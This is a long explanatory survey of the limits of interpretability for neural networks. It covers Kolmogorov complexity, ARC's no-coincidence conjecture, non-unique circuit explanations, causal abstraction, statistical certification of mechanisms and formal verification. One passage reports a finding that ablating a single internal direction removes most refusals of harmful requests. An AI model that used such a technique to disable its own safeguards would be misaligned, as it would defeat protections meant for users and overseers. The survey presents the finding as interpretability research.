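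Causal abstraction is a framework that matches the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network and tests whether changing them has matching effects. Adolfi and colleagues do not analyse it, but a lower bound follows from the clause networks. An algorithm that has no intermediate variables and always outputs 0 matches a clause network on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking such matches over all inputs is therefore coNP-hard, even for an algorithm this simple.

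Other work restricts the claim so that software can check it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts a circuit for one task and turns explanations of it into claims about a finite set of inputs. A solver can then check whether the circuit gives equivalent outputs on those inputs and whether each connection is necessary.

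## Can the shortest explanation be computed, and must a short one exist?

An algorithm can always find the smallest circuit that matches a network on a given input by trying every subset of units. This kind of search fails if an explanation may be any computer program, because some programs never stop, and no algorithm can find the shortest explanation in every case. A short exact explanation does not have to exist. Whether one must exist when it only has to make a surprising fact plausible appears to be an open question.

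### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in 1,000 strings of n bits. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

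The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) when given x. If a network computes f, one program for f consists of the network's weights and a short routine for running them, so K(f) can't be much larger than the size of the weight file. It can be much smaller. For example, if a network with a billion weights outputs 0 on every input, a one-line program computes the same function.

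### Why no algorithm computes it

The proof is based on Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words" seems to describe a number in thirteen words, but by definition that number has no description shorter than twenty words.

Suppose an algorithm computes K. A program B could then go through all strings, shortest first, and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. Such a string exists, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. B contains only the algorithm for K, a loop and the number 1,000,000. If B is shorter than a million bits, this is a contradiction, because B prints a string that no program that short can print. If B is longer, a large enough number in place of the million gives the same contradiction, because writing a trillion instead of a million adds only a few digits to B.

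As with halting, the failure is one-sided. An algorithm can run all programs shorter than x in parallel and record the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of the recorded program eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may still print x.

The shortest exact explanation of a network can't be computed in general, even though real networks are finite. If it could, a program could search for the first network whose shortest exact explanation is longer than a million bits, then run that network on the program's input. The program would itself be a shorter explanation of the network, which is a contradiction. Every network in this argument can have the same fixed number of yes-or-no inputs, but the running time of the candidate explanations is unbounded.

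### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin extended the argument from algorithms to proofs. If a system of axioms is consistent, can verify what a program prints, and has proofs that a computer can check, then there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x.

To see why, let a program S search through all proofs until it finds one that ends in a statement of this form, then print its x. S needs only a proof checker and the digits of L, so if L is large enough, S is shorter than L bits. If S found such a proof, it would print x, and K(x) would be less than L. The system could prove this by following S step by step, so it would prove both the statement and its negation. A consistent system can't do that, so no such proof exists.

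The statement "K(x) is greater than L" is true of all but finitely many strings, but the system can't prove it for any of them. A proof checker for the standard axioms of mathematics fits in a small file, so L is tiny compared with the weights of a language model. Someone might prove that a ten-megabyte program reproduces a network exactly, but nobody could prove from those axioms that no program of one megabyte does the same.

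### With a time limit

The problem becomes decidable if the program must print x within t steps. An algorithm can run each program up to the length of x for t steps and check whether it prints x. It can also prove that an explanation is the shortest by recording that all shorter programs failed. For a string of n bits, this means trying about 2^n programs.

A much faster method probably doesn't exist, because it would break modern cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches, say, a 200-bit key into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The generator and key together are a short, fast description of the output, and a million coin tosses almost never have such a description. A fast algorithm for time-limited complexity would therefore distinguish the two. Most cryptographers believe that secure generators exist, but no one has proved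 it, and a proof would imply that P and NP differ.

### How accurate can a short explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the explanation error of a model f at complexity k as the lowest error that any function g of complexity at most k can achieve:

ε_f(k) = inf { E(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }.

The error E can be the average over a distribution of inputs or the largest error on any input.

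Rao first proves that an explanation with no errors needs K(f) bits, and that any explanation shorter than this by more than a constant disagrees with f on at least one input. Both results follow from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest program for f, because an explanation that always agreed with f would be such a program. They don't imply that large networks lack short exact explanations, since K(f) is not the size of the network. A disagreement on only one of 2^784 inputs may also be harmless.

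Other bounds concern functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. With d inputs between 0 and 1, Rao divides the space into a grid and stores one value per cell. Keeping the error to at most δ takes on the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension replaces d. For example, the exponent is 10 for data with 1,000 features that lie near a 10-dimensional surface.

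These are upper bounds, and a particular function may need far fewer bits. Rao also states a lower bound for every such function, but it fails for constant functions, which a tiny program reproduces exactly. A counting argument gives a correct lower bound. Suppose L is 1, δ is 0.1, and the range of each of 784 inputs is divided into four parts, which gives 4^784 cells, or about 10^472. Each cell contains a bump of height 0.125 that points either up or down. An explanation accurate to 0.1 must get the direction of every bump right, so most of these functions need about 10^472 bits.

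Rao's theorem about random yes-or-no functions also needs a correction. It gives an average error of at least 1/4 for explanations almost as long as the function's full table of outputs. But an explanation that stores 60% of the table and uses the more common value for the rest is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

A network of practical size cannot represent the bumpy functions or typical random functions, because its weights would be a description of the function, and these functions have no description that short.

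### The regulatory impossibility theorem

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations, and negligible explanation error. In the proof, an explanation is interpretable if its complexity is below some human limit, and capabilities are unrestricted if K(f) can be arbitrarily large. An inexact explanation must be wrong by at least the smallest gap between an output of f and any other possible output. Rao argues that this gap is more than negligible for sufficiently complex models.

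But the gap depends on which outputs are possible and doesn't grow with K(f). For yes-or-no outputs it is always 1, and may come from a single wrong answer. For outputs that can be any real number it is 0. For example, a model might add an incompressible pattern of corrections, none larger than 0.001, to a simple formula. Such a model can be arbitrarily complex, yet the formula alone explains it to within 0.001 on every input.

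High capability doesn't require high complexity. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, and its Kolmogorov complexity is low because that measure ignores running time. Some functions provably have no short, accurate explanation, but the claim about AI in general comes from defining capability as complexity.

### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four conditions can't all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness. Their starting point is a model that gives each answer y to a question x a probability Q(y|x). An explanation e of the model's behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute all these probabilities from e to any precision. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when given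 x. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic term, Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + (length of e in bits) ≥ C(y|x).

The proof constructs a program that prints y. The explanation e gives the probabilities, and a standard compression method can use them to encode y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The program can recover y from e and this code, so their total length can't be much less than C(y|x).

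Suppose the correct answer is a 1,000-bit password with no shorter description, and the model gives it a probability of 1/2. Encoding the password then takes about one bit, so the explanation must contain roughly the other 999 bits of the answer.

A program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the model's answer, and it gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no classifier, whose answer is a single bit. It also gives no useful bound if a short program describes how the environment generates its answers. In that case, C(y|x) is on average about equal to the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, and −log₂ Q(y|x) can't average less than the entropy for any model.

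Suzuki and Wang treat limited length as a necessary condition for interpretability. They calculate that a person reading nonstop would read about 4 billion bits a year, while a model with 7 billion eight-bit weights contains 56 billion bits. Nobody can read the weights, but this doesn't show that every exact explanation is equally long, and the inequality doesn't give a bound that large.

Applying the same proof to many questions at once gives a stronger result. If a network reliably recalls a million random ten-digit phone numbers, any exact explanation of the whole network needs about 33 million bits, because it has to contain the numbers. An explanation that long can still be easy to understand, as a phone book of the same length is.

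The inequality is sound, but the quadrilemma follows from it only if a "complex" environment means one whose individual answers need long descriptions, and a "faithful" explanation means one that gives every probability exactly. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate faithfulness to future work. They also prove a result that counts against Rao's definition of capability. An environment's probabilities can be arbitrarily complex while a model with a short, complete explanation performs almost as well as the best possible model.

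### True claims without short proofs

Chaitin's statements have no proof of any length in the system concerned. A true claim that a network with n yes-or-no inputs always outputs 0 can be proved by recording all 2^n runs, but it may not have a short proof. In complexity theory, a proof system is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some proof of every true claim and no proof of any false one. If NP and coNP differ, some true claims of this kind have no short proof in any given proof system, though these may not include claims about the networks people train. If NP equals coNP, some proof system has a short proof for every such claim.

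A claim with only long proofs in one system may have a short proof in another. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009) describes a conjecture that no proof system for propositional logic is best, and compares it with Gödel's discovery that proofs of arithmetic statements can be much shorter in a different system. If the conjecture is true, failing to find a short proof in one system is weak evidence that no short proof exists.

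### The no-coincidence conjecture

People often have good reasons to believe a claim they can't prove. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this principle into a conjecture about circuits, which Eric Neyman set out in *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits therefore rearranges the 2^(3n) possible strings. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

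If n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. In a random rearrangement, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so there should be about a million such outputs. The probability that there are none is about e^(−2^20), or 1 in 10^455,000. Some circuits nevertheless have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

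The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The advice string serves as the explanation. For the bit-flipping circuit, it could point out that every gate flips its input.

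### Why only 99% of random circuits?

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The reason is that any ordinary circuit D with n inputs can be converted into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. The new circuit flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and otherwise leaves its input unchanged. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, and deciding that is coNP-hard.

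Random circuits almost never have this copy-or-flip design, so V can accept every circuit that has it, whether or not D ever outputs 1, and still meet the 99% condition. V can then satisfy the conjecture without solving the hard problem, but its acceptance of such a circuit doesn't show that the circuit has property P.

Neyman gives another example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, and will probably accept many that don't.

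The 99% could refer to all random circuits or only to those without property P. Jacob Hilton of ARC says the two versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with property P tends to zero, which he thinks is very likely.

ARC first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But a verifier could check this well enough without any explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't work for property P, because if n is 300, a verifier would need about 2^300 runs to expect to find a single counterexample in a typical random circuit.

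### What would follow if it is true or false?

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has a short, quickly checkable reason for having P, even if there is no short proof. ARC calls such reasons heuristic arguments. They make a claim plausible without ruling out exceptions.

Even if the conjecture is true, there may be no fast way to find the advice, and people may not be able to understand it. ARC wants explanations that software can use, for instance to estimate how often a rare failure will happen, whether or not people can understand them. The conjecture is about circuits and applies to trained networks only by analogy. A trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one, and ARC thinks this surprising fact should have an explanation too.

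If the conjecture is false, some circuits have property P without any reason of this kind. Neyman writes that ARC might then stop believing neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. The conjecture could also fail because of a flaw in how ARC stated it.

If NP equals coNP and at most 1% of random circuits have property P, the conjecture is true because V can check proofs of the property. Under the same 1% condition, disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, which implies that P and NP differ. A disproof that assumes some standard hardness conjecture might be easier to find.

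### The case for and against

A counting argument supports the idea that property P always has a cause. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits. If each had an independent chance of 1 in 10^455,000, or about 1 in 2^1,500,000, of having property P, it would be almost impossible for any of them to have it by chance. A circuit that does have it must therefore have it because of how its gates fit together. Neyman also reports that in ARC's experiments, when small circuits were generated to have the property, the reason they had it was immediately obvious from their structure.

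But a circuit may have a structure that takes exponentially long to describe, just as a true claim may have only exponentially long proofs. A single verifier also has to recognise every kind of structure that can produce the property, including kinds nobody has thought of. Small circuits provide little evidence about this. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, looks for a counterexample but acknowledges that its attempt relies on assumptions the conjecture doesn't allow. Neyman points out that a refutation could show that every verifier misses some circuit without producing a specific one.

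*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

### Where the conjecture stood in late 2026

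The conjecture still appeared to be open in December 2026. According to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 but had not worked on it directly for some time, although ARC's belief in its overall research plan depends partly on it.

By 2026 ARC was concentrating on a related idea, the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as the claim that, for any network architecture, some "mechanistic" method estimates average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs. Winer acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but such a method works from the weights and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has a mechanistic method that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons with random weights.

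ARC hoped to replace the word with a formal test. The squared error of an average over t random samples shrinks like 1/t, so the errors summed over all t grow without limit. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method whose squared errors add up to a finite total. They found such methods for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random formula. Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, which makes the main one very likely false. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

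Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, and the counterexample doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture. But it makes a simple formal definition of "mechanistic" less likely, and without one it is hard to say exactly what kind of explanation ARC is looking for.

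## What can a finite number of tests establish about a mechanism?

Researchers usually test their explanations of what happens inside a network rather than prove them. They run the network on a sample of inputs, change some of its internal values, and check whether the outputs change as the explanation predicts. Such tests can refute an explanation, and enough of them can establish how often it holds, with a known risk of error. But if several explanations would pass every test, more testing can't show which one is right.

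### Many explanations of one small network

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. A network can compute it from two units, a = ReLU(1 + x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(1 − x1 + x2). The output is |a − b|/2, which takes two more ReLUs to compute.

| x1, x2 | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To describe this network as a set of logic gates, someone has to decide which values of a and b count as "on". If only 2 counts, a computes "x1 and not x2", b computes "x2 and not x1", and the output is 1 if either is on. If 1 also counts, a computes "x1 or not x2", b computes "x2 or not x1", and the output is 1 unless both are on. Both descriptions fit every value in the table, but they differ in which unit detects the input (0, 1). In the first, b detects it by turning on, and in the second, a detects it by turning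 off. Testing every possible input therefore doesn't determine a single explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. To test whether the usual criteria achieve this, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, and they searched it in two ways:

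- They tried every circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such that the gates in one layer determine those in the next. There were about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. The test was an interchange intervention, which patches some units with their values on another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

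Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. In further experiments, as the hidden layers grew from two units wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

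These networks are tiny, and larger ones might behave differently. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 128 units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments either.

Whether it matters that different explanations can pass the same tests depends on what the explanation is for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But passing the tests doesn't justify the claim that a network uses one algorithm rather than another that also passes.

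### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The number of algorithms that pass also depends on how researchers are allowed to match an algorithm's variables to a network. A network may spread one variable over many units, so researchers who use causal abstraction often apply a reversible transformation to a layer's values, replace some of the resulting numbers with those from another input, and reverse the transformation. They usually allow only linear transformations, which assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions in the space of its unit values. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the transformation to be linear.

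Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different values in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output results from some combination of values;
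- the network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Because different inputs produce different values in the layer, a sufficiently complicated transformation can recover the input from those values and compute any variable of the algorithm from it. After a swap, it can set the layer to values that make the network's output match the algorithm's. The transformation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

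An experiment with language models of 31 to 410 million parameters shows that this happens in practice. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With flexible transformations, the algorithm for this task passed 100% of interchange tests even in untrained models with random weights. With linear transformations, the results tracked the models' ability to do the task more closely.

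Linear transformations may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but unrestricted transformations make the test almost meaningless. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The linear restriction is therefore a reasonable assumption for language models, but the interchange tests don't check it.

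Testing on new inputs can expose some empty matches. Sutter and colleagues trained a transformation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Their theorem shows only that a perfect transformation exists, not that training on limited data will find one that works on new inputs.

### How much evidence does a claim need?

Once a claim is precise enough to be true or false of each possible mechanism, we can ask how many experiments it takes to establish it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu et al., 2026) answers this for claims of the form F(θ) > c, where θ is the mechanism and F is a quantity that depends on it, such as how often an intervention on a circuit succeeds. A certificate at error level α is a rule for deciding when to accept the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever accepting it must be at most α, however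 long the experiment continues.

The central quantity is the information distance from the true mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false:

D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here θ′ ranges over the mechanisms for which the claim is false, and those arbitrarily close to them. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the results of experiment a, and wₐ is the share of runs that use it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence one run provides on average for the true mechanism over θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per run against the rival that is hardest to rule out, under the best plan of experiments.

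He and colleagues prove that a claim can be certified exactly when D* > 0. If D* = 0, a certificate accepts a true claim with probability at most α, however many runs it uses. If D* > 0, a certificate that is sure to accept the claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* runs on average. An adaptive method approaches this minimum as α becomes very small, without knowing the mechanism in advance.

Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units passes an interchange test more than 90% of the time, and the best set actually passes 94% of the time. The nearest false case is that this set passes exactly 90% of the time, so

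D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01023.

At α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 2.996, so the minimum is 2.996/0.01023, or about 293 interventions. In simulated audits with 42 candidate sets to choose from, the median was 1,280. If the best set passes only 91% of the time, the minimum rises to about 5,230 and the median to 22,500. The number of interventions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true pass rate and the threshold.

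D* can be zero because the experiments don't reach the relevant part of the mechanism. He and colleagues construct a recurrent network and a chain without feedback, each with four units, whose outputs after two steps are the same function of their inputs. The networks differ in integrated information, which measures how much a system's parts constrain one another and which one theory identifies with consciousness. No number of input–output tests at that delay can distinguish the networks, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 runs.

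### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of bits contained an odd number of 1s. All reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carried this information, the researchers gave a set of units the values they had after another sequence, let the network read a few more bits, and checked whether its answer now fitted the other sequence. At a threshold of 90%, the smallest set that passed had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

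Language models also varied. To complete sentences that contain two names, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, needed three attention heads. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed. A narrow enough question can therefore have a unique answer, even though Méloux and colleagues found many answers to broader ones.

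A circuit's size is a poor predictor of how many interventions it takes to certify the circuit. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small passed 90.5% of the time, barely above the threshold, and certifying that three heads were enough took a median of 93,916 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair passed 96.3% of the time, and certifying that two heads were enough took 528.

He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences with two names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim, and 89% of these counts were within the predicted range. All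 220 certified sets also exceeded their thresholds on new samples. For the other three claims, 200,000 interventions were not enough because the threshold was 98% and the most-tested sets passed between 98.0% and 98.1% of the time.

A common alternative is to test every candidate on the same batch of prompts and report the best result. This favours candidates that did well by luck. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claims in 3,600 simulated audits.

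One passing set of heads is enough to establish the claim "at most three heads are enough". There were up to 10^26 possible sets, but this hardly affected the number of tests needed, because only tests run after a search proposed a set counted as evidence about it. The search must still find a good circuit before an auditor can certify it, and that remains difficult.

Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough requires evidence against every smaller set. For a model with 336 heads, ruling out all 56,280 pairs took about 113,000 interventions. Ruling out all sets of three would require testing about 6.3 million sets. He et al. could establish the exact circuit size, at the 90% threshold, for only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

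### What does a certificate cover?

A certificate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs and a stated intervention. In the audits on capital cities, the prompts came from six templates and 67 countries. The intervention replaced the outputs of certain heads at the last token with their outputs on a prompt about another country, and it succeeded if the model then preferred the other country's capital. A certificate at the 90% threshold does not show whether the claim holds for other wordings of the question, or what happens when the same heads are set to zero. It also allows the intervention to fail on up to a tenth of the prompts.

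The same limits apply to claims about safety mechanisms. In five models, He and colleagues certified that removing a single direction from the model's internal values stops it from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Each audit needed only 120 to 200 queries, and removing the direction reduced the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. But the requests came from a fixed collection of 572, and a response counted as a refusal only if one of 23 phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens. Refusals of other kinds of request may not depend on this direction.

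As with sufficient reasons, random sampling can't show that an explanation has no exceptions. At α = 0.05, about 3,000 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, and about 3 million rule out one in a million. A claim of no failures has D* = 0, because the failure rate could be positive but arbitrarily small. If there are N equally likely inputs, the smallest possible positive failure rate is 1/N, and ruling it out takes about 3N random runs, more than the N runs needed to test every input once. Establishing the claim with fewer runs requires a proof that covers many inputs at once.

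### Auditors without access to the network

Interventions require access to the network's internal values, but many people affected by automated decisions see only the decision and an explanation from the company that made it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare such a company to a nightclub bouncer who turns a customer away and lies about the reason. They prove that a user who queries a remote service can't rely on a single explanation to reveal discrimination, because the service can construct one that hides the discriminatory features.

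Several people may be able to catch a lie by comparing their cases, just as one accepted paper could refute the imaginary journal editor's explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such a comparison needs. In their model, an explanation consists of a region around an input and a simple rule that supposedly matches the classifier there. The auditor sees randomly drawn inputs with their decisions and explanations, but can't choose inputs or look inside the classifier. From these, the auditor tries to estimate how many of the explanations have rules that are wrong too often within their regions.

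An input provides evidence about a region's rule only if it falls inside that region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all inputs, the auditor needs roughly 1/λ inputs in the worst case, and about that many are enough, apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy. If each region contains one input in a million, an audit therefore needs on the order of a million inputs.

Regions can be much smaller than that when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, either a linear rule is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or its region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, such a small region contains less than one billionth of the data.

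The lower bound assumes that at least one feature varies continuously and that the regions are small compared with the accuracy required. It shows that any auditor will fail on some classifier and set of explanations, but not necessarily on all of them. The framework also leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a region or a rule. For data with few features, the regions may be large enough to audit. Otherwise, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors need greater access to the model. An auditor who could generate realistic inputs inside a region and run the classifier on them would not have to wait for such inputs to appear.

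### When honest scores are not enough

Even an accurate explanation may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that give every feature a score, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Both are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline inputs. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

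Suppose a loan model depends only on income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 0 and the baseline income is 1. If the model's output is 0 for the applicant and −1 at the baseline, completeness gives income a score of 1. As income rises from 0 to 1, the output might fall steadily, or it might rise at first and then fall. A small increase in income would hurt the applicant in the first case and help in the second, but the score is the same in both.

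Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two different behaviours near an input, no rule based only on such scores is guaranteed to distinguish them better than random guessing. A rule that recognises every model of the first type with a probability of at least 80% can also mistake models of the second type for the first with a probability as high as 80%. The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously near the input and that some baseline values lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which ordinary ReLU networks can do.

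Experiments suggest that this worst-case result also matters for neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tables of data, but not on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

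Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first stating exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the loan applicant, one run with the higher income would show whether that increase helps.

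## What can verification software prove about explanations today?

Each calculation a verifier makes covers every input in a region, so it can sometimes prove that an explanation has no exceptions, which random tests cannot do. By late 2026, researchers had used verifiers to prove that circuits match small image classifiers on all slight variations of a few pictures. They had also proved limits on the error of simpler networks that stand in for single layers of a language model. The same tools could not yet handle a whole language model. The guarantees are stronger for some models designed to make explanations easier to prove.

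### How a verifier works

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the network has the property on every input in the set. The set is usually a small region, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than 0.01. Like the range checker described earlier, the verifier computes a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. If every value in the output range satisfies the property, the proof is complete.

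As with the earlier network g, the ranges may be too wide to prove a true claim. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives [−1, 1]. Splitting the input range in half narrows the result to [−1/2, 1/2], and splitting it into a thousand equal pieces still leaves an error of up to 0.001.

Better verifiers also record how each value depends on the input. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the difference is x − x = 0. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU bends at 0 and no single linear formula fits. The verifier can write ReLU(x) as x/2 plus an error between 0 and 1/2. When it subtracts, the x/2 terms cancel, but it treats the two errors as unrelated, so it can only place the difference in [−1/2, 1/2]. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x, and if x is negative, both are 0. The difference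 is 0 in each case, which completes the proof.

If n units can fall on either side of 0, there may be 2^n cases. Verifiers therefore split the units that seem to matter most, drop a case as soon as the bounds settle it, and stop at a time limit. The result is a proof, a counterexample or "unknown".

Loose ranges are a particular problem for explanations. To check that an explanation matches a network, a verifier usually has to bound the difference between their outputs, and the explanation and network often share much of their computation, like the two terms in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

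Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, which held its sixth edition in 2025. Its networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs to an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. A large network can be easier to verify than a small one if the input region being checked is so small that the inputs to most of the network's ReLUs stay on the same side of 0.

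### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation can also help to construct a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Running a model on every list proves how accurate it is, but there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who knows that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it can instead write a proof that checks how strongly the model attends to each number compared with each smaller one, and how reliably it copies the number it attends to. This takes far fewer calculations than running every list.

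The proof must still assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds on accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. They may largely cancel out when the model runs, but a worst-case bound has to add them up.

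Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to networks that learn to combine elements of a finite group, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks trained on that group, their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Both studies used tiny models, and people first had to work out the mechanism by hand.

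### Circuits with proofs

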